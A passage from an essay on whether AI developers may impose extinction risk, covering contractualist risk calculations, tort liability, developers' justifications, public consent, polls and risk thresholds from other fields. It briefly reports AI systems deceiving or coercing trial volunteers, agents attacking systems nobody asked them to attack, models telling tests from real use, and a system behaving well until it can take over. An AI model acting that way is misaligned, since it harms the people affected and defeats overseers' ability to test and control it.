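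The sick woman's claim is also weaker than the comparison suggests. Arthur does not threaten the people he fails to help, but a developer who launches a dangerous system to save her endangers other people, like the surgeon whose operation might blow up the hospital.

### A child and an old person

So far everyone has faced the same risk, but people of different ages have different amounts to lose. As an illustration, suppose AI adds ten years to everyone's life if it goes well and kills everyone immediately if it goes badly. Without it, a child has 70 years left and an old person has 10. Each person's expected gain in years is

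10 − risk × (years left + 10).

| Risk of death | Child | Old person | Stronger complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gains 2 years | Gains 8 years | The old person's, against a ban |
| 15% | Loses 2 years | Gains 7 years | The old person's, against a ban |
| 20% | Loses 6 years | Gains 6 years | Equal |
| 25% | Loses 10 years | Gains 5 years | The child's, against the launch |

If the risk is below 12.5%, both the child and the old person gain, so neither has a reason to reject the launch in favour of a ban. At 15%, the child would be better off without AI, but ex ante contractualists would still permit the launch because the old person would lose more from a ban than the child would lose from the launch. Hansson's rule would forbid the launch at 15%, because it requires a system of risk-taking to work to each exposed person's advantage. At 25%, the child has the stronger complaint, so ex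 ante contractualists would forbid the launch too.

Adding more people does not change the verdicts of ex ante contractualists. With one child and a thousand old people, they still forbid a launch that carries a 25% risk, even though it would bring a total expected gain of 4,990 years. With a thousand children and one old person, they still permit a launch that carries a 15% risk, despite a total expected loss of 1,993 years.

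If AI adds B years, the two complaints are equal when the risk is B ÷ (B + 40), which is about 5% for two extra years and 50% for forty. With the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's model, it is about 97%, the same limit he reaches by averaging. Contractualism therefore offers little protection against a developer who promises enormous benefits, unless people can reasonably reject a principle that relies on such promises.

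The comparison counts a year lost to a launch the same as a year lost to a ban. A contractualist who thinks killing people is worse than leaving them without a benefit could count the child's loss double, which would lower the limit from 20% to about 17%. Ex post contractualists might also refuse to let the child's possible gain offset her possible death. At a 15% risk, the complaint of someone who loses 70 years, discounted by its probability, is 10.5 years, while that of someone who misses out on ten extra years is 8.5. On that reading the limit is 12.5%, so a launch at 15% is wrong.

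A ban is rarely the only alternative to an immediate launch. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. Suppose a five-year wait would cut the risk from 15% to 5%. Both people in the example would do better by waiting, since the old person would still be alive to benefit. But someone with three years left to live would die before the launch, and would lose about 8.1 expected years from the wait. The child would lose about 8.3 from an immediate launch. The child's loss is larger, so the wait is justified, but a slightly smaller improvement in safety would reverse the result.

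### What the victims are owed

The risk would be easier to justify to victims if they could be fully compensated. Endörfer gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to a falling piece of an aircraft. Jeb was one of ten million people who each faced a one-in-a-million risk. The airline could pay $500,000 to each person who is hit, which Endörfer assumes would fully compensate them, or it could pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Both schemes have the same expected value for each person, so ex ante contractualists have no reason to reject the 50 cents. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after the injury that he has already been paid.

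One reply is that most people are averse to risk and would prefer the insurance. Endörfer answers that a larger advance payment, such as $10,000, would persuade them to take the money instead but still leave Jeb with far too little. Paying that amount to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while fully compensating the ten or so victims would cost about $5 million. But if enough passengers shared the cost, none of them would have a serious complaint.

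Endörfer prefers ex post contractualism, and he thinks compensation makes it much less restrictive than its critics claim. Once Jeb has been fully compensated, his complaint no longer outweighs the travellers' complaint against a ban, and flights can continue. But compensation does not justify every risk. Firing a loaded gun at people's legs remains wrong even if the gunman pays all their costs.

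Nobody can compensate the dead. Endörfer would permit an activity that foreseeably causes deaths only if banning it would lead to more deaths or comparable harms. Ambulances may run red lights because they save more people than they hit, but they may not do so to deliver cold medicine. A medical AI that occasionally kills a patient through a wrong diagnosis could pass this test if it saved more patients than it killed, but an AI that writes advertising could not.

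No one would be left to pay or receive compensation after extinction, so people would have to be paid in advance. Suppose each person would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death, roughly the rate US regulators use. Paying everyone on Earth for that risk would cost $80 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. At the same rate, a 10% risk would cost a million dollars per person, or $8 quadrillion in total, which is many decades of the world's economic output. Few people would accept a 10% risk of death for a million dollars anyway.

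### Liability before a catastrophe

Ordinary liability makes companies careful because they expect to pay for the harm they do. This incentive fails for extinction, and it weakens for much smaller disasters because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer would lose little more in court over a disaster that killed a million people than over one that killed a thousand.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would have courts make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe in advance, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The patients can sue for their injuries, but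 the accident also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal. A more capable system with that fault might have done far worse. Weil would therefore add punitive damages based on the uninsurable risk the developer took, meaning the risk of harm too large to compensate. He would not require proof of malice or recklessness.

Suppose the patients' injuries come to $10 million, and the court finds that releasing the system carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, the expected harm from that risk is $80 billion. Weil thinks liability can still deter because a developer who expects such bills has a reason to reduce the risk now, even though no court could hear a case about extinction itself.

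He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. An insurer would then have to examine a system before release, and a developer who could not find an affordable policy could not release it. Compulsory insurance also stops a small company from risking damage it could never pay for. Insurance alone would do little about extinction, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim for it. Insurers would care about extinction risk only if they had to cover the punitive damages, and California, where several leading developers are based, does not allow them to.

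The proposal has other difficulties. In the example, the punitive award is 8,000 times the patients' losses, but the US Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit ratio are constitutional. A court would also need to estimate extinction risk, and experts' estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. The most serious difficulty is that the scheme depends on smaller accidents happening first. If a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, there may be no earlier accident to sue over.

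A narrower form of liability has reached Congress. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such liability would help the deceived patients in Weil's example. In early December 2026 the bill was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

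Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, want a court to stop the development instead. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that the groups accuse the companies of knowingly building technology with catastrophic risks. They want the court to bar more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously researching them, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Such an order suits a harm that money cannot repair, and it does not require an accident to happen first.

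Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. It also reported, the day after the filing, that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. The law may not suit their case well, because a private plaintiff can use it only after losing money or property. A person whose only complaint is that an AI company has put her life at risk cannot sue under it.

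## Who may accept the risk, and how much risk other fields allow

The developers have not asked the people they put at risk, but several of them have explained in public why they are going ahead.

### The builders' reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues that if careful companies held back, humanity would either lose these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Anthropic therefore tries to build carefully and still succeed commercially so that competitors copy its safety practices, a strategy he calls a "race to the top".

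In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

Other leaders have given similar reasons more briefly. Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that the upside of AGI was so great that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. In a 2015 email to Musk, later disclosed in litigation, he reasoned that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said that he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, the computer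 scientist Stuart Russell testified that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had described a race the companies could not pull out of.

Amodei is right that the risk is not fixed, but this makes developers more responsible for it. If their choices determine the risk, they have chosen to impose whatever part a slower or more careful programme would have avoided. He also says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. This is a weak standard, because building AI safely could be possible but unlikely. The people at risk need to know how likely the companies are to build it safely at their current speed.

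### If someone else would build it anyway

Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without a certain company. If the company's safety work brings this down to 18%, its presence makes everyone safer. If its entry speeds up the race and the chance rises to 23%, the company has added three percentage points. Others would build AI anyway, so the company is not adding the whole 20%, but it could still be raising or lowering the risk.

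The industry's history gives some reason to suspect that joining the race raises the risk. As Häggström recounts, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new company could say that others were going ahead, but it also gave them another competitor. Amodei concedes that being in the lead "also accelerates the field". His evidence for the race to the top is that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. This may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the added safety is worth the time lost by accelerating the field.

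The argument would also excuse every company at once. If five companies could each build the same dangerous system, and any of them would do so if the other four withdrew, each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change nothing. By that measure none of them adds any risk, although together they create all of it. Every member of a firing squad could use the same excuse. AI companies already assess "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what exists without it, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that they use different baselines. A company that compares each new model with its rivals' latest could find almost no added risk every time while the total kept rising.

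Even a company that adds little risk may have no right to add it. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. George is offered a job in a weapons laboratory, and if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. If only outcomes matter, he should accept. Williams thought this overlooked the importance of George himself doing the work. A new AI company has a weaker excuse than George, because he would fill an existing job while the company would open another laboratory.

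Still, if a company did lower the risk to each person, that would be a good answer to most objections, including Hansson's, because the people exposed would be better off. This defence would justify only the activities that lower the risk, which might include publishing safety methods but need not include training the next frontier model. At most, the more careful companies could use it, because it requires that other companies be more reckless.

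The argument is stronger when it is about authoritarian states, since a national law cannot stop a foreign government. There is a reason to stay ahead of a dictatorship that would use AI to dominate other countries, but winning the race gains nothing if nobody can control the system, because it will kill people whichever country builds it. Häggström adds that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more willing than American ones to destroy the world. The argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic should race OpenAI. Still, a country with a lead could use part of it to work on safety, which is roughly what Amodei now proposes.

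### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed a letter arguing that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). In September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

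He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Axios reported that Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) took the warning seriously but cautioned against using it as a pretext for entrenching US labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing.

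Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In November he suggested a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable model to help improve future models. Meanwhile, Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days as an experiment.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) harshly criticizes how little Anthropic would slow down. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. If six more generations of models lead to a system that Anthropic cannot stop, a 14-day delay for each would total 84 days. Häggström wants the company to stop, alone if necessary, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should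 take every chance to delay it.

Amodei's own September essay supports part of this criticism. He wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research, and 84 days is far less. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations, which is about what he asked for, but he wants the law to impose them on his competitors too.

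Whether one company should stop alone is harder to say. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's view that the chief executives want to disarm but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. This explains why they continue, but keeping one's job is a poor reason to endanger everybody. The better reason is that the remaining companies might be less careful, but its strength depends on the same uncertain comparison as before.

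### Consent and a public mandate

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and asks the family in the back whether he should jump it, which would save them five minutes at a 1% risk of death. The family can say no, but nobody has given the world's eight billion people the same choice about AI, although AI's potential benefits are much greater than saving five minutes.

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient learns the risks of a treatment and can refuse it. Hansson explains in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) why this does not transfer easily to large projects. Letting every affected person refuse would bring back the individual veto, which he rejects, but people who cannot refuse have not given informed consent. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for a public mandate, meaning authorisation by a legitimate collective decision. He thinks a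 mandate would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well.

One reply is that governments already allow this work. Frontier training is legal, and the White House has an accord with the leading companies. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, also asked in *Should GPT exist?* (2023) who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and cars. He has a point about ordinary upheaval, since requiring a vote on every invention would have been absurd. But carmakers did not believe they had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and governments could introduce seat belts after the first crashes.

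A government's failure to forbid something is also weak evidence that the public has authorised it. Russell calls it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies play Russian roulette with every human being. He told NDTV that one chief executive had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate. If governments have neglected their duty, the companies are still responsible for the risk they impose, and the governments that permitted it share that responsibility.

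A real mandate would have limits too. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US election could not authorise a risk to everyone else. A vote can help settle who decides about a tolerable risk, but some risks are intolerable even if a majority approves them. If 51% of people voted to play Russian roulette with the whole population, the other 49% would have a strong objection. Amodei agrees that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which concedes less than giving society a say in whether companies should build it.

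### What people say in polls

Most Americans want more caution with AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center conducted on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. 64% said AI was developing too fast in the US, 8% said too slowly and a quarter said the pace was about right. Eight in ten thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control.

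Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey. Interviewers described "superhuman AI" as exceeding the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sixty-four percent of respondents thought companies should never develop it or should do so only after confirming it was safe and controllable, including 30% who chose never. Another 16% wanted development to continue through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven.

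In March 2026, Quinnipiac (2026) asked US adults whether the government was doing enough to regulate the use of AI, and 74% said no and 13% said yes. A September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

These questions are about regulation and pace, and don't measure what risk of extinction people would accept in return for, say, a cure for cancer. Few polls do. In the closest, by Bryson Gillette, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it. But interviewers asked about each reason separately, so nobody had to weigh the risk against the benefit.

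A commenter on Häggström's blog said he would accept a 1% risk and seriously consider 20%, and was told that people should at least be asked first. Until someone asks a representative sample, it is a guess to claim that the public would take the gamble or to say exactly how small a risk it would tolerate.

### The atmosphere and the colliders

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, raised the possibility that an explosion could cause a global catastrophe by setting off a runaway nuclear reaction in the air. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They found that the hot gas would radiate away more energy than nitrogen reactions would release. But they still called further work "highly desirable", partly because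 the experimental evidence was poor.

That document appeared a year after the first test, code-named Trinity, so the decision to go ahead rested on earlier calculations. General Leslie Groves and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer were in charge, working in wartime secrecy and without independent review. They were right about the atmosphere, but bomb calculations could go badly wrong. Designers expected the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one isotope of lithium would behave.

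The colliders received more open reviews. In 1999, after public alarm about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), the director of Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York asked four physicists to examine the danger. They considered black holes, a collapse of the vacuum, and strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched. They gave theoretical arguments and also pointed out that high-energy cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used similar evidence to put the risk from strangelets below about one in 50 million. Brookhaven started the machine in 2000.

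Adrian Kent objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that a risk limit of one in 50 million still allows 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Such limits were upper bounds on the risk rather than estimates of it, and the theoretical case for safety was stronger. But some physicists had called the limits reassuring without first asking how small they needed to be. Kent argued that, to be consistent with ordinary radiation policy, the risk could be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. One of the Brookhaven reviewers, Wit Busza, also led an experiment at the collider, so the reviewers were not independent.

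CERN commissioned its own review before starting the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Most of the five reviewers worked at CERN, and a CERN committee checked their report. The reviewers did fix a weakness in the cosmic-ray argument. A black hole produced by a cosmic ray would probably fly through the Earth, but one produced in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. So the reviewers also relied on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap even fast black holes, yet have survived.

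Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg found a more general problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A safety argument gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound, so the full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the estimated risk is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument behind the estimate contains a serious mistake and the true risk is one in 10,000. The possible mistake alone adds one in ten million to the overall risk, a hundred times the original estimate.

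These precedents give AI developers little support. The people in charge of the bomb and the colliders believed that the feared catastrophe was practically impossible, while several leaders in AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. The collider physicists could also cite countless natural collisions over billions of years as evidence of safety, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

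### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries set risk thresholds, which are stated maximum probabilities of harm. The table compares the paper's examples with two figures people have suggested for AI.

| Activity | Probability | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 in a billion | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing, per flight-hour |
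| UK nuclear power, unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 | Death of a member of the public, per plant-year |
| UK nuclear power, broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | Death of a member of the public, per plant-year |
| AI, according to Russell | About 1 in 100 million | Human extinction, per year |
| AI, according to Aaronson | 2% | Existential catastrophe, in total |

The aviation limit is set per flight hour, so an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year can reach a yearly risk of about three in a million and still meet it. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade comes to at least 1% a year, about a hundred times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable and a million times Russell's limit.

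Even this comparison is generous to AI, because the nuclear limit applies to one person's risk of death. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. If the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be about one in 800 billion a year. The rule was not designed for extinction, so extending it that far is speculative. But Russell's limit, which he compares to the background risk from asteroids, looks lenient next to that figure.

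No one could show that a frontier model meets any of these limits. Aviation engineers can test parts and study decades of failures, while estimates of AI risk are mostly expert opinion. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. AI companies therefore mostly use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Most of these arrangements are voluntary.

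Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and then use that figure to help set capability thresholds. Otherwise a company can react to every dangerous capability without saying what chance of disaster it is willing to accept. They warn that a strict numerical limit would tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They also regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set the limits, which fits Häggström's demand for a public mandate.

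### Two per cent, again and again

Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admits that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström treats this as a limit on the risk from AI development in general, but Aaronson was describing the risk he might accept for one benefit. The figure is also one man's preference, and someone else's may be zero. A rule that respected the lowest figure would give that person a veto, which raises Hansson's dilemma again.

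A 2% limit would be disastrous if it applied to each release separately. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after ten and 49% after 35. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

The risks from different releases may not be independent. If they all depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether a shared training method works, then surviving the first release is good evidence that the others are safe, and the total risk could stay close to 2%. But developers change their methods and later models are more capable, so surviving past releases is a poor guarantee of surviving future ones.

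Separate limits for each company have the same problem. If five companies each kept their own total risk to 2%, the combined risk would be nearly 10%. Keeping the combined risk at 2% would require someone with authority over all five, including any in other countries, and nobody has that authority.
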